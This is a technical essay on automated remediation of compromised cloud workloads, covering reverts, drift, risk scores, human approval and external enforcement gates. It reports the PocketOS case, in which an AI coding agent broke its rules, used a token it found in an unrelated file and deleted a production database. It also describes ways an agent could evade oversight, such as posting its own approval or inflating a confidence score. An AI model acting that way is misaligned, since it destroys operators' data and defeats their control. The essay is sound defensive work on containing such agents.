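Stolen credentials still work after a revert, as they do after a patch. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes malware that infected more than 500 JavaScript packages, searched for GitHub and cloud credentials, and sent them to the attacker. An attacker with a cloud key can log in without touching the clean container.

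On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed an earlier break-in and replaced its credentials, but over several days rather than all at once. According to GitHub's advisory, the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. The attacker published malware on 19 March and, after the team removed it, published more on 22 March. Docker advises revoking every exposed credential before issuing any replacement. This interrupts the company's own services until the new credentials are in place, so a person should decide when to do it. The agent can save time by listing every credential that the suspect workload could read.

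Stolen credentials also let an attacker change things outside the image. The attacker might create a new account, widen an existing role, or add a firewall rule that lets them back in. The team has to compare the current accounts, permissions and network rules with their approved versions. Repairing altered customer records requires restoring them from a backup, which can lose orders placed since the backup was made, so the database team makes that decision.

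The attacker may also have a foothold on another machine. When someone ran the malicious Trivy program on a developer's computer, it installed a script that started automatically, waited five minutes and then checked for more software to download. Changing the shop's images would not remove that script. Some common Trivy set-ups also give the container power over its host through access to the Docker socket, a control channel for all the containers on the machine. Docker tells anyone who ran the malware this way to treat the whole host as compromised. The agent would then have to replace the host too, using the host's own golden image.

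Recreating a virtual machine from a saved image of the old one, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, is sensible when changing the machine type, but after a break-in the saved image would contain the intruder's files. The agent may save such an image as evidence but must start the replacement from the golden image.

Official advice on a later attack, against the JavaScript library axios, combines these steps. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* tells organisations to return to a known safe state, downgrade to one of two named versions, and replace credentials that may have been exposed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* also advises checking that no unauthorised files remain.

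### Built-in rollback and the repository

Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* shows how the built-in command `kubectl rollout undo` returns a service to its previous revision, or to one that the user chooses by number. The command restores only the Pod template, the part of the description that defines the containers and their labels, as Kubernetes' *Document that only pod template is considered for triggering a deployment* explains. If the agent has also changed the number of replicas, the rollback doesn't change it back.

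The command doesn't apply any of the five tests. In the shop's example, it would go from version 42 to version 41. The revision history has a column for the reason behind each change, but Kubernetes leaves it empty unless somebody fills it in, so the agent may not find out that version 42 was a security fix. Repeating the command is also dangerous. After a rollback from 42 to 41, the "previous" revision is 42, so an agent that retries after a timeout can bring back version 42 and its malware. A typed action such as `revert(service, digest)` avoids this, because running it twice gives the same result.

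Many companies keep the description in a code repository and let a deployment system, such as the widely used Argo CD, copy it to the cluster. If Argo CD's self-heal option is on and the agent changes the image directly in the cluster, Argo CD tries to restore the repository's version after five seconds by default. The agent detects that version 42 is back and changes the image again, and the two programs can keep undoing each other's work. With self-heal off, the agent's change lasts until somebody updates the repository for another reason, such as to correct a setting. That person could bring version 42 back without knowing it.

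The agent should therefore propose its revert as a change to the repository. By default, Argo CD waits up to three minutes between checks for changes, and isolation can limit the damage until then. Argo CD's own rollback command isn't available while automatic syncing is on. The agent shouldn't have permission to turn syncing off to use it, because that would also let every other direct change persist. After the revert, the agent has to compare the running digests with the one it requested, because Argo CD might not retry the same change after a failed sync, which would leave the image being replaced still running.

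At the "act after approval" level, the shop's entry could look like this, with example numbers.

| Field | Replace a compromised web image |
|---|---|
| Operation | Change the image digest in the repository |
| Target | Web tier |
| Environment | Production |
| Maximum | One replica at a time, one revert a day |
| Conditions | The new digest passes all five tests; the agent has saved the evidence from the suspect replica |
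| If no image passes | Isolate within the existing limits, prepare a rebuild and escalate |

The shop's earlier entry for reverting a bad release also required that the revert not undo any security fix. That condition is too strict after a compromise, because an older image with a flaw that nobody is exploiting is usually safer than one containing malware.

### Reverting drift

Drift is an unapproved change that makes the live system differ from its description. In an example from the training company Panaversity, the repository specifies three replicas and somebody raises the number to ten by hand. With self-heal on, the tool returns it to three. According to a forecast published by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, AI agents will do this more generally and reverse unauthorised changes "instantly".

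An agent that reverses drift assumes that the description is right and the live system is wrong. After a compromise like the one in version 42, the description itself is wrong, so restoring it reinstalls the malware. An intruder's change, such as adding an unapproved container, can also look like ordinary drift. Deleting the container makes the system match the description again, but the intruder keeps whatever credentials they used to create it. If a security alert is open on the workload, the agent should treat such a change as part of the attack and save the evidence before reverting the change.

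The drift may also be an engineer's emergency fix. Suppose the shop is overloaded during a sale and an engineer raises the web tier from four replicas to ten. If the agent sets it back to four, it removes 60% of the capacity while customers are trying to pay. If the engineer has instead blocked an address that is attacking the shop, the agent removes the block when it reverts the change.

The shop can let engineers record a temporary exception that covers one setting for, say, four hours. The agent can read exceptions but not write them, and it leaves the setting alone while the exception is in force. When the exception expires, the agent asks the engineer whether to keep the change and, if so, proposes adding it to the repository. The deployment system has to apply the exceptions too, or self-heal will undo the change in seconds.

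If no exception covers a change, the agent can quickly reverse one that exposes the shop, such as a newly opened port or a widened access right, provided the team has approved that action in advance. It should ask before removing extra replicas or a new block on traffic. An engineer's name on the change doesn't prove that the engineer made it, because an intruder may be using the account, so the agent should ask through a channel that the account doesn't control.

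An exception should suspend only the automatic reversal and leave every other check in force, because emergency fixes can be wrong. Azure Front Door's protection system had correctly blocked some faulty data, but on 9 October 2025 engineers cleaned it up by hand in a way that bypassed the protection, and the data spread. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

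## Choosing an action and deciding when a person must approve

When a remediation agent finds a suspect web replica, it may be allowed to isolate the replica and to propose a revert or a patch. The system then has to choose the first step and decide whether a person must review it beforehand. Two actions with the same chance of success can do very different damage when they fail, so the chance of success is a poor basis for these decisions.

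### Blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, give the example of restarting a database and clearing a cache (temporary copies of data kept for speed), which may each have a 70% chance of fixing an incident. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

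The blast radius is the set of services and users that an action could harm, weighted by importance. Dai and colleagues use a map of service dependencies to calculate a simpler version, which is roughly the share of services likely to show trouble within 60 seconds of the action. This version counts every service equally, so a payment service has the same weight as one that makes thumbnails.

Reversibility is the likelihood that someone can undo the action fully and in time. Dai and colleagues estimate it from records of past attempts to undo each action.

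To estimate how uncertain the system is about an action's effect, Dai and colleagues train five models to predict whether the action will resolve the incident, partly resolve it, or fail, and measure how much the predictions differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the case is unlike anything in the training records. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the five models can share a mistake, and an intruder who forges the logs corrupts the input to all of them. An agent should therefore not act alone when uncertainty is high, but low uncertainty shouldn't give it any extra authority.

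In a security case, the team also has to consider whether the action destroys evidence and whether the attacker can come straight back, neither of which these quantities measure.

### GuardedAct's score

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines blast radius and reversibility into one score. In its system, GuardedAct, a language model reads a diagnosis and ranks possible fixes. Each fix must be one of five typed actions: restart a service, drain it (send it no new work while it finishes the old), shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its request rate, or roll back its configuration.

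GuardedAct then tries each candidate in a simulated copy of the system. Small stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator follows the effects of the action from service to service for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius of an action $a$ is

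$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\,p(s \mid a)$$

The sum covers the services within three steps of the target on the dependency map. The weight $w(s)$ is the traffic that service $s$ handles, scaled from 0 to 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the fraction of the simulated minute that $s$ spends degraded. Weighting by traffic is better than counting every service equally, but a payment service may handle far fewer requests than a photo server and still matter much more.

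The score, called rollback confidence, is

$$RC = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r)$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the candidates for this incident and $r$ is the reversibility of that type of action. GuardedAct executes the action by itself if $RC$ is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person. Rearranging the condition shows how large a blast radius each action may have:

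$$\frac{B}{B_{\max}} \le \frac{0.4}{1 - r}$$

| Action | Reversibility $r$ | Runs alone if $B$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Limit request rate | 0.45 | 73% of $B_{\max}$ |
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | Any value |

A configuration rollback always passes, because its score can't fall below 0.9 however many services it degrades. This is bad for security, because a rollback can reopen a port that somebody closed to stop an attack, and a simulator that measures only service health won't detect this.

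Dividing by the worst candidate also hides the absolute amount of harm. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 0.3 in one incident and the worst candidate has 0.5. The ratio is 60%, so a person has to decide. In another incident the restart has a blast radius of 3 and the worst candidate has 10. Now the ratio is 30%, and GuardedAct restarts the service by itself, although this restart does ten times as much harm as the first. The language model can even loosen its own limit by accident, since adding one terrible option to the list makes all the others look safer. A team that wants to use the formula should replace $B_{\max}$ with a fixed number chosen beforehand, and add a ceiling on $B$ that applies to every action, including configuration rollbacks. (GuardedAct does label each action's risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the rule for acting alone doesn't use the label.)

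The reversibility values come from only 30 recovery records, an average of six per type of action, and they don't transfer well to other systems. Cai and colleagues give draining a reversibility of 0.20, whereas Dai and colleagues' model gives draining connections 0.88 in one case. The two systems define reversibility differently, and "draining" may not refer to quite the same action in both, so a team has to measure its own values.

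### What the GuardedAct trials found

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, into a test social network on Kubernetes. They ran 100 trials for each fault.

| | Model acts directly | Typed actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services that the fix degraded | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
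| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

The typed list alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in collateral damage, and it is the easiest part of the system to copy. The simulation and the gate together accounted for the rest.

The recovery times can't include a realistic wait for approval. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than the version without simulation, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves 0.6 seconds for human review, even though a third of the actions went to a person. A company that requires approval in this way should expect much slower recoveries whenever an action is sent to a person.

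Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. When Cai and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3, only 5% of actions went to a person and recovery rose to 94%. But when they removed the gate, recovery fell 14 to 20 points below the full system, to about 70%. It is odd that escalating 5% of actions should make a difference of more than 20 points. Perhaps the gate also steers the system towards a safer candidate when it rejects the first one, but Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until somebody does, 0.6 is a starting value to test before using it in production.

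The direct-execution baseline used a GPT-4-generation model, so a current model would probably do less damage without a gate. None of the faults was an attack, and the simulator would miss malware that leaves the service running normally. GuardedAct can still act alone on the wrong service if the diagnosis is wrong.

### A budget for false remediations

A false remediation is an action that fails to fix the problem or makes it worse. Dai and colleagues let the operator set a limit on how often this may happen, and train the agent to repair as much as it can within that limit:

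$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{repair reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{false remediations}] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's decision rule and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The agent earns 1 point for resolving an incident, earns nothing for a partial fix or an escalation, and loses points for a failed action. It can also wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing, options that many automated systems don't include.

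When an incident arrives, the system calculates the blast radius, irreversibility and uncertainty of each candidate action and rejects any action that exceeds the limit on any of the three. It ranks the remaining actions by expected value and executes the best one only if that looks better than escalating. Unlike in GuardedAct, a good score on one quantity can't make up for a very bad score on another.

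In one test, the payment service lost contact with part of the network. The standard runbook (a list of prepared responses) would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The system rejected the restart because it scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55. It drained connections instead, which was within all three limits, and the incident ended 52 seconds later.

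Dai and colleagues tested the method on a 41-service train-booking application with 11 kinds of injected fault. The agent learned from 8,320 recorded decisions, but these came from a simulated operator that made a quarter of them at random.

| | Runbook | Fixed escalation threshold | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 76.1% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| False remediations | 18.3% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
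| Cases escalated | 0% | 43.8% | 36.5% |

The agent's success rate overstates its performance because it includes incidents that people resolved after an escalation. If people fixed every incident escalated to them, the agent resolved only about 42% of the cases by itself. The runbook resolved 76.1% without human help.

The false remediation rate may also make the full method look better than it is. The formula suggests that the 11.2% is a share of all decisions. If so, since the agent acted in at most 63.5% of cases, at least 17.6% of its actions failed, which is hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%. It is fairer to compare methods at the same escalation rate. When each escalated about 34% of cases, the full method had a false remediation rate of 11.4% and the fixed threshold had 14.1%. That is a reduction of about 19%, compared with the headline figure of 39%.

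The measured rate also exceeded the 10% budget. The rate was 7.8% with a budget of 5%, again too high, and 16.2% with a budget of 20%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the rate will stay within the budget. By linear interpolation between their results, a team that needed a rate of 10% in this test system would have had to set a budget of about 8%. In a live system, the team would have to find the right setting by measuring the rate.

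For security work, the bigger problem is how success was defined. An incident counted as resolved if the service's measurements recovered within 60 seconds, so an agent that restarted a compromised container would have scored a full point even if the intruder got back in two minutes later.

### Letting only reversible actions run alone

SENTINEL-RL, by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It classifies every possible response as reversible or irreversible and lets only the reversible ones run without a person's approval. The agent must also write an undo script for each action it proposes and attach it to the incident ticket.

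The agent's actions fall into three tiers. It may read logs and query other security tools freely. It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second language model has checked its reasoning. Disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network needs a person's approval.

The published tests don't cover this rule. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it recommends a response, but they report no trial in which the system ran an undo script or the rule prevented any harm. The median of 6.3 seconds for the whole cycle supposedly includes human approval, yet their breakdown of the time stops when the explanation appears on the analyst's screen. They also describe the rule inconsistently, since elsewhere they say no change to the infrastructure can happen without a person's click.

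The rule is still a sensible default, and a team can apply it without a trained model or a simulator. However, even a reversible action needs a limit on its blast radius, because reconnecting a server takes seconds but doesn't recover the orders lost while it was offline. The team also has to judge each action in its setting. SENTINEL-RL treats disconnecting a whole office computer as irreversible, while isolating one of four interchangeable web replicas is easy to undo and affects customers very little.

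### Whether reviewers catch bad proposals

Every system described so far hands its hardest cases to a person, so that person must be able to spot a bad proposal. Yan (2026) tested this ability in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of the actions that overstepped. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole simulated day, or about eight seconds per action.

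Another group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came back to them for approval. Yan added people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is weaker than the figures themselves. A security team can likewise write "ask" in every row of a permission table, which postpones the decisions until people have the least time to make them.

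The information in an approval request strongly affects whether people approve unsafe actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when given a short description of the next step, 43.3% when given the exact details of the command, and 32.5% when also given the user's original instructions and a full log. When the request linked the logged steps and stated their combined consequence, they approved 24.2%, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the linked consequences.

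Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which Yu and colleagues couldn't measure, but fatigue seems a likelier explanation because comments fell and queues grew longer.

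People can miss faults without realizing it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 programmers readily caught faults that made a visible check fail, but often felt confident while overlooking faults that set off no alarm. A tidier display isn't enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that helped people find errors faster and feel surer of their answers, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

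When approval requests are frequent and hard to read, some people stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry.

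These participants were volunteers, programmers and doctors, and none of them was approving changes to a live system during an attack. Security engineers know their systems better than Yan's participants knew their imaginary assistant, so they should catch more, but they are also busier. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 figure from the security vendor Vectra AI that an average security team receives 4,484 alerts a day, 83% of them false.

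A company can measure how well its reviewers check proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting bad proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. If a team plants 20 bad reverts over a few months and its reviewers approve eight, they catch about 60% of bad reverts. The test will also quickly show whether reviewers are approving proposals without checking them.

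A team should require human approval only for the few decisions where review is worth the delay, but it shouldn't remove reviewers altogether. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security operations.

### When approval is worth the wait

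A rough calculation shows which decisions those are. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal is bad, $q$ the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, and $H$ the harm it would do. Waiting for the reviewer takes $T$ minutes and costs $D$ per minute on average. Asking is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,H > D\,T$$

This leaves out the good proposals that people wrongly refuse. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests.

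Suppose, for illustration, that the agent wants to isolate a web replica, 30% of such proposals are mistaken, each mistake costs $20, and the reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes. Review then saves an average of $4.20 per proposal. If an active intruder costs $50 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, waiting costs $500, so the agent should act without approval.

Now suppose the agent proposes reverting the whole web tier. Only 10% of these proposals are bad, but each bad one costs $5,000, so the same reviewer saves $350 on average. With the suspect replica already isolated and a firewall rule in place, the remaining risk might cost $5 a minute. A 15-minute wait then costs $75, less than the review saves, so the agent should ask for approval. Isolating the replica first gives a person time to consider the larger change.

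### Escalating less when staff are busy

In the last part of Dai and colleagues' method, the system learns to escalate less as the people on call get busier. It escalated 27.8% of cases at half load and 2.8% at 80% load.

The calculation above shows why this can make sense. Suppose the reviewer of the web revert is exhausted, catches only 30% of bad proposals and takes an hour to answer. The review now saves $150 and the wait costs $300, so the agent would do better to go ahead without it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation, where sending more actions to a tiring reviewer lets more dangerous ones through beyond a certain point. But the simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way and includes no measurements of real reviewers.

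The rule fails during a large attack. Suppose 200 containers raise alarms within an hour. With reviewers at half load, the rule would send them about 56 cases. Once those cases had pushed the load to 80%, it would send about six out of 200. The limits on blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty would still apply, so the agent wouldn't restart the payment database. But it would choose whether to wait or take one of the remaining actions with almost no supervision, while intruders may be tampering with its evidence. If that tampering raises the share of bad reverts from 10% to 40%, even the exhausted reviewer saves $600, while the wait costs $300. An attacker could also set off decoy alarms to raise the load.

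Conklin and colleagues propose measuring how busy the staff are separately from how exposed the system is to attack. A heavy workload would hide only low-value notifications, while high exposure would bring more cases to a person however busy everyone was. They designed this for submarine crews and haven't tested it. They also warn that the number of alerts is a poor measure of workload because attackers can influence it, although another part of their design uses that number.

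A workable rule for a cloud team is that the reviewers' workload may change how the agent asks for approval, but never what it may do without approval. If a careful review takes five minutes, 200 separate requests would keep one engineer busy for almost 17 hours. The agent can instead group alarms that share a cause and send one request per group, listing every affected service. The engineer can approve the change for one service first, then extend it to the others once it works. Meanwhile, the agent continues isolating replicas up to its cap, and the system calls in more people.

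### One compromised web container

Suppose an intruder is running a program in one of the online shop's four web replicas, having got in through a photo-resizing library added in the current release. Nobody has tampered with the image. A corrected library is available, and the previous release, which had no photo uploads, passes all the tests for a known-good image. The table compares the four possible responses, with times estimated for this shop.

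| | Isolate | Terminate | Revert | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | Up to 30 seconds | About ten minutes after approval | Several hours, with tests and a staged rollout |
| Evidence | Keeps memory and files | Destroys both | Destroys both on every replica it replaces | Destroys both on every replica it replaces |
| Outage | One replica until a replacement starts | One replica until a replacement starts | Photo uploads stop for all customers | None if the patch is good; errors on the canary if it is bad |
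| Recurrence | The replacement has the same flaw | The replacement has the same flaw | Closes the hole | Closes the hole if the patch is complete |

Terminating is the worst first move here, because it destroys evidence without being faster than isolating. Reverting and patching both close the hole, but neither is quick enough to stop an intruder who is copying data now. A defensible order uses all four:

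1. The agent isolates the suspect replica, within its limits, and the controller starts a replacement.
2. The agent requests a checkpoint of the suspect's memory and saves the logs of all four original replicas, also within its limits.
3. The agent turns on a firewall rule against attacks on the photo library, without asking if the team has already tested the rule.
4. A person approves the revert, and the agent replaces the web tier one replica at a time.
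5. A person decides when to replace the passwords and keys that the suspect replica could read.
6. A person approves the patched image, which goes out through a canary and brings photo uploads back.
7. A person approves terminating the quarantined replica once the investigators have what they need.

Published guides differ on whether to collect evidence or isolate the workload first. A post on AWS's security blog recommends collecting memory, disks and logs before isolating. *Kubernetes incident response*, from the cloud security vendor Wiz, includes a first-hour checklist that recommends blocking the network within 15 minutes and copying memory afterwards. Isolating first is the better default for an automated agent, because a checkpoint can take minutes. Isolation may break connections that an investigator would like to see, so the agent should save a list of open connections immediately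 before blocking them, if it can do so from outside the container in a second or two.

Isolation may also fail without warning. Wiz notes that Kubernetes network rules work only if the cluster's network software supports them, and that they don't affect Pods that share their host's network connection. Those Pods need a firewall rule on the host. The host needs protection too, because an intruder may try to destroy it to hide what happened. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* advises turning on termination protection for the host and labelling the Pod as part of an investigation so that administrators leave it alone. AWS doesn't offer termination protection for its cheaper spot machines.

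The revert comes before the patch because the firewall rule may not stop every form of the attack, and the patch takes hours. The shop could skip the revert if the rule has blocked several variants of the attack and a tested patch is nearly ready. Losing photo uploads for an afternoon might then do more harm than the remaining risk. Weighing the two is a business decision, which is another reason for a person to make it. The team should replace the passwords after the revert, since an intruder could steal new ones from a replica that still has the flaw. If someone is already using the stolen keys, the team should revoke them at once and accept the interruption.

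The request for the revert should let the approver judge the consequences without reconstructing the incident. It could state that the change moves all web replicas to the previous image, identified by its digest, and that photo uploads will stop for every customer. It could also state that the revert will not remove any other security fixes and that the agent has saved the logs of the replicas it will replace. Software should fill in these facts from the live system, because the agent's summary could repeat a mistake in its diagnosis. Each fact should link to the record it came from.

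The agent never treats an unanswered request as approved. The suspect replica stays in quarantine, and the request goes to the next person on the list. If the same alarm appears on a replacement, the agent's isolation entry no longer applies, and a person must choose whether to block photo uploads, run on fewer replicas or take the shop offline.

If the intruder's program is encrypting files on a shared disk, the agent instead follows the shop's separate entry for that case and terminates the replica first.

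## Enforcing the limits outside the model

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental businesses. In doing so, the agent broke its written rules against reckless changes. Like a remediation agent, it was trying to fix a fault it had found in a cloud system, although it was a coding assistant and nobody was attacking the company.

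### The PocketOS deletion

According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. To delete it, the agent looked for a token, a key for sending commands to the company's hosting provider, Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full power over the account. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

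The agent had instructions not to guess, and not to run destructive commands in the code repository unless someone asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if it was deleted on the website, but erased it at once if it was deleted through the API, the interface that programs use. Railway staff explained the same difference to another customer in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). That customer's volume had disappeared eleven days before PocketOS's.

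Crane believed the backups had gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. Railway recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

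| Limit | Likely effect on the agent's request |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | None, since the agent already had them |
| Read-only rights for the agent's own account | None, since the agent used someone else's token |
| Token for one project and environment | Blocks the deletion only if the token is for a different environment |
| Token for domain changes only | Blocks the deletion |
| No network route from the agent to Railway's API | Blocks the deletion |
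| 48-hour delay on deletions | Allows the deletion, but staff can reverse it |

Crane wrote that nobody could narrow Railway's tokens, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. Neither describes a token that allows only certain operations. The domains were probably production domains, so even a carefully chosen project token might have been able to delete the volume.

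### Separating the proposal from the change

A remediation agent has to cause some changes, so a team can make it send every proposed change to a gate instead of cutting it off from the provider. The gate is a separate program with its own account, and it checks each proposal against the policy, the approval and the rollout plan before any change is made. The agent holds no credential for changing production and can't edit the gate's code, rules or records.

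Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute, and put the gate in front of the last group. They write the gate as a function:

$$g(a, E, \Pi, I) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

$a$ is the proposed change, $E$ is the evidence collected so far, $\Pi$ is the policy, and $I$ is the set of conditions that must always hold, such as "three web replicas are healthy". The gate protects only against dangers that $\Pi$ or $I$ covers, and it can still allow a harmful change if the evidence is out of date.

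In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) built such a system for Kubernetes. Its planner, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, has no permission to change the cluster. It returns one of four typed actions, such as adding a replica or restoring the previous image. A validator checks the plan against a list of forbidden targets and a set of caps, including limits of one extra replica and one eviction. Just before execution, the system also checks the cluster's current state, including its disruption budgets and the number of repairs under way.

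Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed 78 plans from language models. The validator allowed 77 and rejected one, which specified three replicas where the cap was one. The system also stopped all 11 inputs they had designed to break the rules. That is a small sample, and the faults in their live trials were slow services and bad releases, not attacks. Some of the 77 allowed plans may still have been the wrong repair, even though they stayed within the limits.

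One setting in ARBITER would be dangerous in security work. It lets a plan skip human approval if the planner gives it a high enough confidence score, so a misled model could avoid review by outputting 99%. The experiments didn't use this setting. They required approval for every plan, although the test software gave it automatically.

Approvals must also reach the gate by a route that the agent can't use. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) surveyed several agent platforms and found none that sends approvals through a channel the agent can neither read nor write. Amazon's AgentCore runs its policy checks outside the agent's code, but the checks can only allow or deny, and the user's confirmation travels through the same session as the agent's requests. The approver should sign in to the gate directly. If the shop instead accepted approvals in a chat room where the agent can post, the agent could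 approve its own proposal.

### What each layer can and cannot express

The gate itself may have a bug, or somebody may find a way around it, so the cloud platform needs its own limits too.

**Cloud identity permissions** determine whether an account may perform a given operation on a given resource. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AWS setup in which the agent's role has a permission boundary, a limit that excludes production changes even if someone later grants the role more rights. An organisation-wide denial also blocks high-risk operations from every account except the one that executes approved changes. This denial matters most for forgotten credentials. If a developer leaves a powerful key in a file, as happened at PocketOS, the agent may find it, but AWS will refuse its request for a blocked operation. However, identity permissions can't always check the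 details of a request, such as which port a firewall rule opens.

An agent's permissions should also depend on whom it is acting for. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends allowing a request only if both the agent and that person have the right to make it. That way, an employee who can't delete firewall logs can't get the agent to delete them either.

**Kubernetes roles** list the operations an account may perform on each type of object, usually within one namespace (a named section of the cluster). Podala Narasimha advises giving agents read access by default. They should not be able to run commands inside Pods, read stored passwords, issue tokens for other accounts or change roles, because each of these can lead to wider powers. A role can forbid deleting Pods altogether, but it can't limit deletions to two Pods an hour, because Kubernetes checks each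 request without counting earlier ones. A role also can't allow scaling from four replicas to three while forbidding scaling to zero.

**Admission policies** inspect the content of a change before Kubernetes accepts it, so they can forbid zero replicas and require that an image comes from the company's registry, has a valid signature and is named by its digest. But a policy that checks only the request can't verify that the image works with the current database. It also can't enforce an hourly limit, because it keeps no record of earlier requests.

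Podala Narasimha's sample policy stops agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero or changing the namespaces that run Kubernetes. It applies even if an agent bypasses the gate with a stolen token from its own namespace. But the sample has two gaps that a team copying it should close. First, it protects the descriptions that keep Pods running but not the Pods themselves, so an agent with the right to delete Pods could delete them one by one. Second, it matches only accounts in a namespace called `agents`, but in the proposed architecture the changes are made by tool programs with accounts in another namespace. The text says that the policies should cover both sets of accounts.

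**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a stolen key is useful. He and Yu's broker issues a credential only after checking the request, and restricts it to the approved operation and resource where the platform allows. The credentials last 900 seconds on AWS, the minimum for this type. He and Yu report 60 seconds on Kubernetes, but a team should confirm that its own cluster issues tokens that short. But an expiry time doesn't limit the number of actions. At one request every two seconds, an agent could evict 450 Pods in 900 seconds.

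A **broker** is a gate that also holds the credentials and records past actions, so it can count them. All copies of the broker must share one counter, and each must reserve its place in the count before acting. If two copies counted separately, an agent could alternate between them and take twice the allowed number of actions.

The broker can also limit each permission to a single use. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), each permission is for one exact action on one target, so an agent with permission to empty a test machine can't use it on the production database machine. When many clients made 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions at the same time, exactly 82 succeeded, one for each permission. If a reply gets lost, the permission still counts as used, because the change may already have happened.

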